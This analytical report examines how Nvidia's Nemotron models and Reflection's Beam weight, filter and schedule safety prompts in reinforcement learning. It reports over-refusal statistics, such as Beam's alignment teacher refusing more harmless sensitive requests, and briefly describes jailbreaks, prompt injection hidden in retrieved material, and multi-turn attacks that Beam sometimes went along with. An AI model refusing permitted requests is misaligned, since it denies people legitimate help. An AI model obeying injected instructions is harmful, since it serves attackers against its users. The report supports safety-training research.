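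The supervised data came from four existing collections, including Aegis2.0, and from new synthetic prompts. Nvidia used classifiers and the prompts' labels to choose a type of response for each prompt. The model might offer support such as a helpline, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer the harmless part of a request and ignore the rest. Answering only the harmless part suits borderline prompts better than refusing or complying fully, but Nvidia doesn't say whether the reinforcement learning rewarded it.

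Nvidia's description of the main stage also omits the number of safety prompts, their share of each batch, the balance between the two safety environments and the rule for scoring them. Some rewards in this stage came from a reward model trained on human preferences and given written principles on topics that include safety. It's unclear whether this model scored the safety environments. The main table of results contains no safety test. Nvidia released a collection of the environments and data, which may reveal the number of safety prompts, but that wouldn't be enough to determine the effect of a different share.

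Each step used 256 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt. The description contains no evidence that the 21 environments were weighted equally. If they were, the two safety environments would supply about 24 of the 256 prompts in each step, or 9.5%.

Nvidia does publish a share for a different behaviour, a "low-effort" mode with shorter reasoning. Low-effort prompts made up 2% of the reinforcement-learning prompts at first, or about five per step, and later 1%, or two or three per step. Nvidia reports that the mode improved on a wide range of benchmarks. A small share can evidently shape a behaviour already covered in supervised training, but learning when to refuse is probably harder than learning to be brief.

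### Filtering and ordering the prompts

Nvidia took its selection method from a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the steps:

1. Nvidia runs the supervised model on every task and records how often it passes.
2. It drops the tasks with a 100% pass rate.
3. It fixes the proportion of each domain in every batch.
4. Within each domain, it favours tasks whose pass rates are near a target, using a bell curve. The target falls steadily during training, so the tasks get harder.
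5. When progress levels off, it measures the pass rates again with the best checkpoint so far and builds a new sequence.

Fixing the proportions prevents the largest dataset from dominating. Nano's datasets ranged from 690 office tasks to 135,000 science questions, so sampling in proportion to size would have given the office tasks about 0.2% of each batch. Nvidia doesn't publish the proportions it used instead.

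The Nemotron 3 Nano report compared this easy-to-hard order with random sampling, keeping the domain proportions the same. Random sampling biased the model towards easier tasks and kept it from learning the harder ones well. This was a controlled comparison of order, but Nano's mixture of checkable tasks had no safety environment.

The fixed proportions apply to the prompts drawn, whereas the sampler in Multi-Task GRPO applies them to the groups that survive filtering. Nano's easy-to-hard order should reduce the difference between each domain's share before and after filtering. If every domain had a target pass rate of 80% early in training and 20% late, about 97% of groups of 16 near those targets would be useful, so each domain's share of the useful groups would stay close to its planned share.

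That works only while the recorded pass rates are accurate. A jailbreak that the model soon learns to refuse keeps its old difficulty label until the next measurement, even if most of its groups have become unanimous.

### What happens to harmful prompts the model already refuses

Nvidia doesn't discuss this case, so what follows is inference. It assumes that Nvidia measured each pass rate on 16 answers, though Nvidia doesn't give the number.

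Suppose a developer has 10,000 harmful prompts and the supervised model refuses them 99% of the time on average. The filter's effect depends on how the failures are spread across the prompts.

| Pool | Prompts left after filtering | Chance that a remaining prompt gives a useful group |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses every prompt 99% of the time | About 1,485 | 15% |
| The model always refuses 9,800 prompts and refuses the other 200 half the time | 200 | Nearly 100% |

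In the first pool, the filter discards 85% of the prompts without making the rest more useful, because the remaining prompts are no harder than the discarded ones. The model just happened to fail on them at least once when Nvidia tested them. In the second pool, the filter keeps exactly the prompts the model can still learn from. Real pools are probably closer to the second, because Qwen's filtering of WildJailbreak suggested that a prompt's wording largely determines whether the model refuses.

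If the developer also fixes the domain proportions, the filter makes the remaining prompts come up more often without reducing safety's share of the sampled prompts. If harmful prompts fill 12 of the 256 places in each step, training draws harmful prompts 12,000 times over 1,000 steps. Each prompt would appear about once with the original pool of 10,000, but 60 times with the filtered pool of 200. Sixty appearances per prompt is close to the repetition in the failed 30-prompt run described earlier.

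Nvidia's attacks on the early checkpoint should make this less of a problem for jailbreaks, because they supply prompts that the model was bad at refusing. The filter would then mainly remove attacks that had stopped working by the end of supervised training.

The rule drops only tasks with perfect pass rates, so it also keeps jailbreaks that the model always answers harmfully. These jailbreaks would come late in the sequence, after training on easier ones that may have made some refusals possible. Qwen's filter would have discarded them before training.

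Nvidia drops plain harmful requests and benign but sensitive questions from training once the model has mastered them, which creates the risk described earlier that its behaviour on them will later change. Measuring pass rates again would reveal such a change only if Nvidia also retested the dropped tasks, and it isn't clear from Nvidia's description whether it did.

### Two other Nvidia schedules

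Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, mostly trained one domain at a time. They started from the same base model as Nano and, after supervised training, ran these stages:

1. instruction following, for about 180 steps
2. science questions, tool use and structured output together, for about 70 steps
3. on-policy distillation from the best earlier checkpoints, for 40 to 50 steps
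4. human preferences, for about 30 steps
5. long documents, for about 30 steps
6. competitive programming
7. software engineering

Safety was a small part of this schedule. By the counts listed, the supervised data included 4,000 safety samples out of more than 26 million. In reinforcement learning, the only safety prompts that Yang and colleagues describe are in the human-preference data, and three more stages followed without any. The preference stage had a KL penalty, but their general recipe has none, so the later stages may have had nothing to preserve the model's refusals.

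Yang and colleagues say that training one domain at a time rarely harms what the model learned earlier, which seems to conflict with the severe regressions that Nvidia reports for single environments. They also found that mixing other domains into the long-document stage lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks. But they ordered their stages to limit regressions. For example, instruction training lowered human preference scores, so they put it first and used the preference stage to repair the loss. They still saw noticeable fluctuations between stages and used distillation to recover lost ability.

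The finished model beat Nano on nearly all the benchmarks, including IFBench, a test of instruction following, where it scored 82.9 to Nano's 71.5. Training in sequence therefore doesn't have to leave a model with severe regressions, although the two models also had different supervised data. None of the reported benchmarks measures refusals.

Their software stage also treats hard tasks differently. It drops tasks the model always solves and a random 90% of those it never solves. Applied to harmful prompts, this rule would discard most of the model's worst failures.

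In the first stage of reinforcement learning for the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia trained the model on all environments together, including safety, and used Nano's method for ordering tasks (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). Nvidia notes that as environments are added, each one supplies fewer prompts per batch, which weakens its training signal. It therefore also trained more than ten specialised teachers and used on-policy distillation to pass their skills to the main model.

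The only teacher devoted to safety covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model retrieves with a tool, such as a support ticket. For areas without a specialised teacher, the teacher is a copy of the main model from the end of the mixed stage. These areas probably include refusals of ordinary harmful requests, though Nvidia doesn't say so.

If it does, harmful prompts that the model always refuses could still be useful. In the distillation, the advantage of each token $y_t$ is

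$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt and the text so far. Suppose the teacher starts a refusal with probability 0.99, but training on other domains has lowered the student's probability to 0.90. If a refusal and a compliance each begin with a single distinct token, a sampled refusal gets an advantage of about +0.10 on that token and a sampled compliance gets −2.30. This pulls the student back towards refusing even if it refused in every rollout, because the advantage doesn't depend on differences within a group. The distillation data would have to include harmful prompts, and Nvidia doesn't report how many it has.

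The schedules differ in when safety prompts appear and what comes after them. Super's supervised data included about 45,000 safety samples, and Nvidia expanded this to about 135,000 for Ultra by adding translations into six languages.

| Model | Supervised safety samples | Safety prompts in reinforcement learning | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | Not stated | Human-preference stage | More checkable tasks, without a safety environment |
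| Super | About 45,000 | Mixed stage, from the first step | Software engineering, then human preferences |
| Cascade 2 | 4,000 | Human-preference stage | Long documents, programming, software engineering |
| Ultra | About 135,000 | Mixed stage, from the first step | Distillation, including a prompt-injection teacher |

Super's software-engineering stage includes no safety tasks. It trains on that domain alone because the rollouts are too slow to mix efficiently with shorter tasks. If training on a single environment causes severe regressions, this stage could cause some too. The preference training that follows may reverse some of them, but Nvidia doesn't report how refusals changed in either stage.

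### Whether to spread safety prompts through the run

The best argument for spreading harmful and benign-sensitive prompts across batches is that a model can stop refusing harmful requests when nothing in the batch penalises it for complying. Suppose a batch contains only chat and coding tasks, and an update raises their rewards by making the model more compliant. If the model also becomes more willing to answer harmful requests, its rewards won't fall. When the batch includes harmful prompts, unsafe answers get low rewards, which pushes the model back towards refusing. Benign-sensitive prompts similarly discourage the model from refusing too much.

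The correction also grows as refusals weaken, whereas starting safety training late leaves only a few hundred steps to repair them. This argument is strongest for a mixture like Super's, which includes chat and instruction following from the first step, because adding harmless instructions seemed to make Khattar and colleagues' models easier to attack.

Nvidia's regression finding is weak evidence about safety in particular. Nvidia had already reported the same pattern for Nano, whose training mixture had no safety environment, and described the damage from single-environment training as often "un-recoverable". The scores that fell were probably on tests of ability, since neither model's main results include a refusal test. Training on one kind of task also doesn't always weaken refusals, which stayed mostly intact in Khattar and colleagues' runs on mathematics alone.

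Nvidia compared training on one environment with training on many, but a developer deciding when to add safety needs to know the effect of training on the other 19 environments without the two safety ones. Ultra's results support the claim that mixing produces broad gains, since scores rose on ten of eleven benchmarks between supervised training and the end of the mixed stage, and fell by 0.6 points on the other. But none of these benchmarks measures refusals, and there is no matching run without safety prompts.

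If the finding holds for safety environments, a final stage made up only of safety prompts could damage reasoning. The finding is a weaker objection to DeepSeek's schedule, because DeepSeek added its safety prompts as part of a wider mixture.

Spreading safety prompts still looks like the better default when general instructions are present from the start, because of the risk to refusals rather than Nvidia's regressions. Spreading them requires prompts that the model sometimes fails.

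## Beam: a fixed five percent for safety

Unlike Nvidia, Reflection reports how much of each batch its safety prompts filled. Safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5% in the reinforcement learning of Beam's alignment teacher, with one harmless safety task for every five harmful ones. These are one developer's settings, and Reflection reports no run with a different weight or ratio.

Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded the Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection in 2024, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. Beam, its first open model, has 501 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. Reflection released the weights on 16 October 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). People who download Beam can run it without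 an external filter, so its refusals have to come from training.

### Where the 5% applies

Of Beam's two teachers, only the alignment teacher trained with the 5% weight. Reflection describes no safety tasks in the reinforcement learning of the agentic teacher, which learned mathematics, science, programming and web search. The other 95% of the alignment teacher's mixture covered:

- following instructions, both in single messages and across conversations
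- using tools and working with a simulated user
- answering questions about long documents without departing from them
- open-ended conversation, scored by a reward model calibrated to human judgments
- factual questions, with partial credit for admitting ignorance (about 3% of the mixture)
- questions about the model's own identity

None of these is a block of mathematics or programming, so Beam's 5% is not the safety share of a reasoning batch. A developer who used 5% in a run like SAVeR² would be mixing safety with very different tasks than Beam did.

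| Stage | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Alignment teacher, supervised fine-tuning | 1.62% of examples, 0.18% of tokens |
| Alignment teacher, reinforcement learning | 5% |
| Agentic teacher, reinforcement learning | No safety tasks described |
| Distillation into Beam | Not stated |

If the two teachers had generated equal numbers of rollouts, safety would have made up 2.5% of the total. The agentic run was probably much larger, which would make that share even smaller.

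In the first row of the table, safety examples were about a ninth as long as the average example, so their share of tokens was far below their share of examples. In distillation, Reflection averaged the loss over all the tokens in a batch, which gives long responses more influence than short ones. If safety tasks made up 5% of the distillation tasks and were as short as in the supervised data, they would supply about 0.6% of the tokens.

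### What the safety tasks contain

Safety tasks made up 5% of the alignment teacher's mixture. Harmful tasks were about 4.2% of the whole mixture and harmless safety tasks about 0.8%.

Harmful prompts made up 83% of Beam's safety set, which falls between the two highest fractions that Kim and colleagues tried for TARS. The figures aren't equivalent, because TARS counted everyday instructions among its harmless prompts, while Beam's everyday requests were in the other 95%. Counting those tasks as harmless would lower Beam's harmful fraction to about 4%.

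The *Beam Model Technical Report* divides the safety tasks into four categories. Most tasks are single-turn requests, some harmful and some harmless. Every multi-turn task has at least one harmful turn. The jailbreaks come from Reflection's testers, outside vendors and the security company Gray Swan. The tool-use tasks involve dangerous tool calls or instructions an attacker hid in material the model reads.

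Reflection mentions harmless requests only in the single-turn category. If the other categories had few or none, the teacher would have had little practice telling a suspicious but legitimate tool call from a dangerous one. The tilt towards refusal in tool use could then be much stronger than the 1:5 ratio indicates.

### How the judge scores gray-area requests

An answer passes on a harmless task, while a refusal or a pivot passes on a harmful one. The judge gets extra context for some categories. For a jailbreak, it receives the plain request behind the disguise, so it doesn't have to decode the attack to recognise the intent. For a multi-turn task, it receives the earlier conversation, and for a tool-use task, it also receives the unsafe action.

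Reflection's own test suite, Iris Safety Evaluations, shows how gray-area requests fit this two-way rule. It sorts requests into four layers:

| Layer | Scored as | Beam's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Harmless | 87.7% |
| Gray area, but permissible | Harmless | 70.8% |
| Gray area, but harmful | Harmful | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Harmful | 94.7% |

Reflection says the training judge is similar to the one in this suite. If it used the same definitions, it would count a response as "answered" even if the response stayed general or left out details. The model could then pass by giving a careful answer to the shopkeeper who asks about shoplifting methods.

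The same definition is less helpful on the harmful side of the gray area, because a response that engages with the request but withholds everything dangerous still counts as "answered" and fails. Reflection accepts this in testing because it errs toward caution. In training, a group with four dangerous answers and four carefully limited ones would get eight rewards of zero and no gradient, so the policy could improve on such a prompt only by refusing or redirecting the user.

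Reflection tested the judge on 600 responses, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 91.5% of the time. The annotators often disagreed about whether a response was a refusal or a pivot, but this doesn't affect the result because the scoring rule treats the two the same.

### How refusals changed

Reflection reports that, on its conversational tests, the trained teacher refused or redirected harmful requests 8.3% more often than the supervised model and answered harmless ones 10.5% less often. During distillation, the rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests fell by 4.4%, and the rate of answering harmless ones rose by 9.9%. These are relative changes, so an 8.3% rise from 50% would give about 54%, not 58%.

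Dividing Beam's final score of 88.9% on harmful requests by $1.083 \times 0.956$ gives an estimate of about 86% for the earlier supervised model. The same method works for harmless requests.

| Model | Refuses or redirects harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model (estimate) | 86% | 83% |
| Alignment teacher (estimate) | 93% | 74% |
| Beam | 88.9% | 81.5% |

The estimates assume that Reflection used the same test throughout and measured each change against the previous stage. If it measured both changes against the supervised model, the estimates would differ by less than a point.

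The teacher's unsafe responses fell by about half, from 14% to 7%, but its failures on harmless requests rose from 17% to 26%. The odds of refusing or redirecting rose by a factor of about 2.2 on harmful requests and 1.7 on harmless ones. Most of the change therefore looks like a general move towards refusal, with only a modest improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The harmless requests in this test all touch on sensitive subjects such as weapons, fraud or self-harm. Reflection also ran Beam on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Beam refused 2.3% of these and redirected 1.1%, close to the rates for other open models. Any over-refusal that remained after distillation was mostly limited to sensitive subjects.

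### Why distillation reversed much of the change

The student started from the same checkpoint as the teachers, not from the trained alignment teacher. Before the on-policy distillation, Reflection fine-tuned the student on the teachers' supervised data and sampled responses. On safety tasks, the student learned only from the alignment teacher. Beam's final scores fall between those of the supervised model and the alignment teacher, as we'd expect if the student copied the teacher incompletely.

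But incomplete copying is probably only part of the explanation. By the estimates above, Beam kept about 40% of the teacher's gain on harmful requests but only about 16% of its loss on harmless ones. Something else in the distillation seems to have made the student more willing to answer. One possible cause is the agentic teacher, which supervised all the programming, science and search tasks, and for which no safety training is described in its reinforcement learning.

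Reflection looked for a related problem that it calls "split-braining", in which the student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on the prompt's style. Reasoning held up when Reflection put hard problems into conversational prompts, but the student sometimes needed strong cues to show behaviour it had learned from the alignment teacher. A harmful request that looks like a programming task might therefore get a weaker refusal, although these tests didn't cover that case.

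Other tests of tool use gave mixed results. Beam never took the unsafe action when Reflection placed it directly at a harmful decision point. When a simulated user began with a legitimate task and gradually pursued a harmful goal, Beam went along in 14.5% of cases, compared with 4.4% to 52.7% for the other models. These figures can't separate the effect of the safety mixture from that of the merge.

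### How a 1:5 ratio could cause over-refusal

Under the judge's rule, a group of responses to a harmless request can only train the policy to refuse that request less. The rise in refusals on harmless requests must therefore have come mainly from training on other tasks. Harmful safety tasks are the obvious candidate, since they rewarded refusal and outnumbered harmless ones five to one.

The ratio matters most when the policy can't easily tell which kind of request it has received. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 40% of harmless safety tasks and 10% of harmful ones, and the policy has nothing else to go on. With five harmful tasks for every harmless one, a request containing the phrase is harmful with probability

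$$\frac{5 \times 0.10}{5 \times 0.10 + 1 \times 0.40} \approx 56\%$$

Refusing earns the higher average reward, even though the phrase is four times as common in harmless tasks. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks, the probability that a task containing the phrase is harmful would be 20%, and answering would earn more. With five harmful tasks for every harmless one, answering earns more only if a phrase is more than five times as common in harmless tasks.

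Clear requests give the policy much stronger cues, so the ratio should affect them less. If the tilt caused Beam's over-refusal, most of the increase during reinforcement learning should have been on permissible gray-area requests. Beam answers fewer of these than of clearly harmless ones, but that comparison covers only the finished model, and the gap would probably exist at any ratio. Comparing the supervised model with the teacher on each layer would be a better test.

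### Other possible causes

Across its training iterations, Reflection found that refusals of harmful requests improved during reinforcement learning while answers to harmless ones got worse, and that distillation reversed both trends. The repetition makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't identify the cause if all the iterations used a similar ratio, reward and set of other tasks.

The scoring rule alone could have caused some of the over-refusal, because it gives the policy little reason to look for safe ways to engage with a harmful request. Qwen's two runs showed that the reward can matter a lot even when the prompts stay the same.

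Training on factual questions may also have contributed. A correct answer earned 1, admitting ignorance earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0, which taught the model to decline when it was less than half sure. Reflection recognised that this might lead to over-refusal elsewhere and designed the scoring of hedged answers partly to limit that.

The conversation reward penalized unwarranted refusals, and the instruction-following tasks rewarded compliance. Without these incentives, the same 1:5 ratio might have produced even more over-refusal. The published changes reflect the whole mixture, so isolating the ratio's effect would require another run that changed only the ratio.

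### What filtering does to the two numbers

Reflection pruned easy safety tasks before training and discarded unanimous groups during it. The paper doesn't say whether the 5% weight or the 1:5 ratio was restored afterward, so the effective shares may have differed.

The estimated pass rates give a rough idea of how the ratio could have changed. Suppose all harmful tasks shared one pass rate, all harmless tasks shared another, and each group had eight rollouts. At the supervised model's rates, there would be about 4.5 useful harmful groups for each useful harmless one. At the teacher's rates, there would be only 2.4, because the teacher refuses harmful requests more consistently and its responses to harmless ones are less consistent. The tilt towards refusal would therefore weaken as over-refusal grew. Reflection's training tasks were probably harder than its test requests, so the real numbers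 may differ considerably.

Reflection took more care with the factual questions, whose share was only 3%. It sampled 16 responses to each candidate question, discarded questions whose responses all earned the same reward, and sorted the rest into five bands by average reward. It then drew equally from each band so that the factual questions would keep providing a signal throughout training. It describes no such balancing for the safety tasks. Filtering and balancing the harmful and harmless tasks separately in this way would have made the 5% share and the 1:5 ratio more reliable guides to what the teacher learned from.

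### A larger teacher with the same mixture

Reflection also compared alignment teachers with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters, using the same training data and recipe. On an early version of its tests, the larger teacher's over-refusal rate was 48.7% lower in relative terms. Its pass rate on harmful requests was 3.1% lower.

A response passes here if it refuses or pivots, so the larger teacher answered somewhat more of the harmful requests. Reflection acknowledges this as a trade-off.

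The two percentages make the trade look better than it was, because one describes failures and the other successes. Suppose the smaller teacher wrongly refused 30% of harmless requests and responded safely to 90% of harmful ones. The larger teacher would then wrongly refuse about 15% of the harmless requests and respond safely to about 87% of the harmful ones. Unsafe answers would rise from 10% to about 13%, an increase of almost a third. With these invented starting rates, the larger teacher still makes fewer mistakes overall if the test has equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests.

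The larger model seems to be both better at distinguishing the two kinds of request and more likely to answer overall. If it were only better at distinguishing them, both failure rates should have fallen, or at least neither should have risen.

Reflection describes the comparison as "proving" that greater capacity can improve responses to permissible requests. It is one of the few controlled comparisons of size in safety training, but a single pair of early runs is not enough for proof. The 501-billion-parameter model also started from different weights, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of whatever else the larger model had learned before safety training.

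Two models can train on the same 1:5 mixture and still learn from different proportions of harmful and harmless groups. The larger teacher may always pass a task that the smaller teacher sometimes fails, and the trainer then discards the larger teacher's groups for that task.

### Carrying a ratio from a small model to a large one

Developers often choose settings on a small model because each trial takes less compute. Beam's size comparison suggests that the balance between safety and over-refusal can change with model size even if the ratio stays the same. Kim and colleagues compared values of λ on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so a developer with a much larger model can't assume the same value will be best.

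If Reflection's result holds more widely, a large model will over-refuse less than a small one at the same ratio and may also be slightly less safe. A developer who used a small model to find the highest acceptable harmful fraction could then probably use a higher fraction on the large one. This is tentative because Reflection compared only two model sizes, both with the same mixture.

The effect of model size can also be confused with that of earlier safety training. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) examined why larger chat models seemed less prone to learn harmful behaviour under GRPO in one training environment. The researchers gave the same training to two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had not been tuned as chat assistants. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, although chat models of the same size showed little harmful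 behaviour. The protection evidently came from safety training, which made harmful responses too rare for reinforcement learning to reinforce. A developer who tunes a ratio on a small base model and then uses it on a large, safety-trained chat model would therefore be changing both model size and safety training.

Reflection handled this problem more rigorously in pretraining. It tested each proposed change to the data mixture on a series of increasingly large models and accepted the change only if the benefit held up across sizes. It reports no equivalent test of the safety ratio. A minimal version would need four runs:

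| Model size | 1 harmless to 5 harmful | 1 harmless to 1 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters | Reported | Missing |
| 501 billion parameters | Reported | Missing |

The missing runs would show whether changing the ratio has the same effect at both sizes. If more harmless tasks greatly reduced over-refusal in the small model but barely changed it in the large one, a sweep on the small model would make the ratio look more important than it is for the large one.

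Reflection's work on forecasting may offer a cheaper first check. It found that it could predict how reinforcement learning would change a behaviour from measurements taken before training. If $\pi$ is the fraction of rollouts that show the behaviour and $L$ is its log-odds, $\ln(\pi / (1 - \pi))$, then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $g$ is how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternatives, in units of the group's standard deviation, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant fitted once from an earlier run. A behaviour becomes more common when $g$ is positive, and its frequency changes slowly when almost all or almost none of the rollouts already show it. A related formula for rewards predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

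A developer could adapt this to compare ratios, though Reflection doesn't report doing so. Refusing has a positive $g$ on harmful tasks and a negative one on harmless tasks. If the two are equally large, the average $g$ for refusing is two thirds of that size in a 1:5 mixture of harmless to harmful tasks, and zero in an even mixture. The developer could score a few dozen groups of each kind with the large model's supervised checkpoint and reweight them to represent different ratios, without new training. This would overstate the effect on requests the model can already tell apart, so it would be better for choosing which ratios to test than for replacing the tests.
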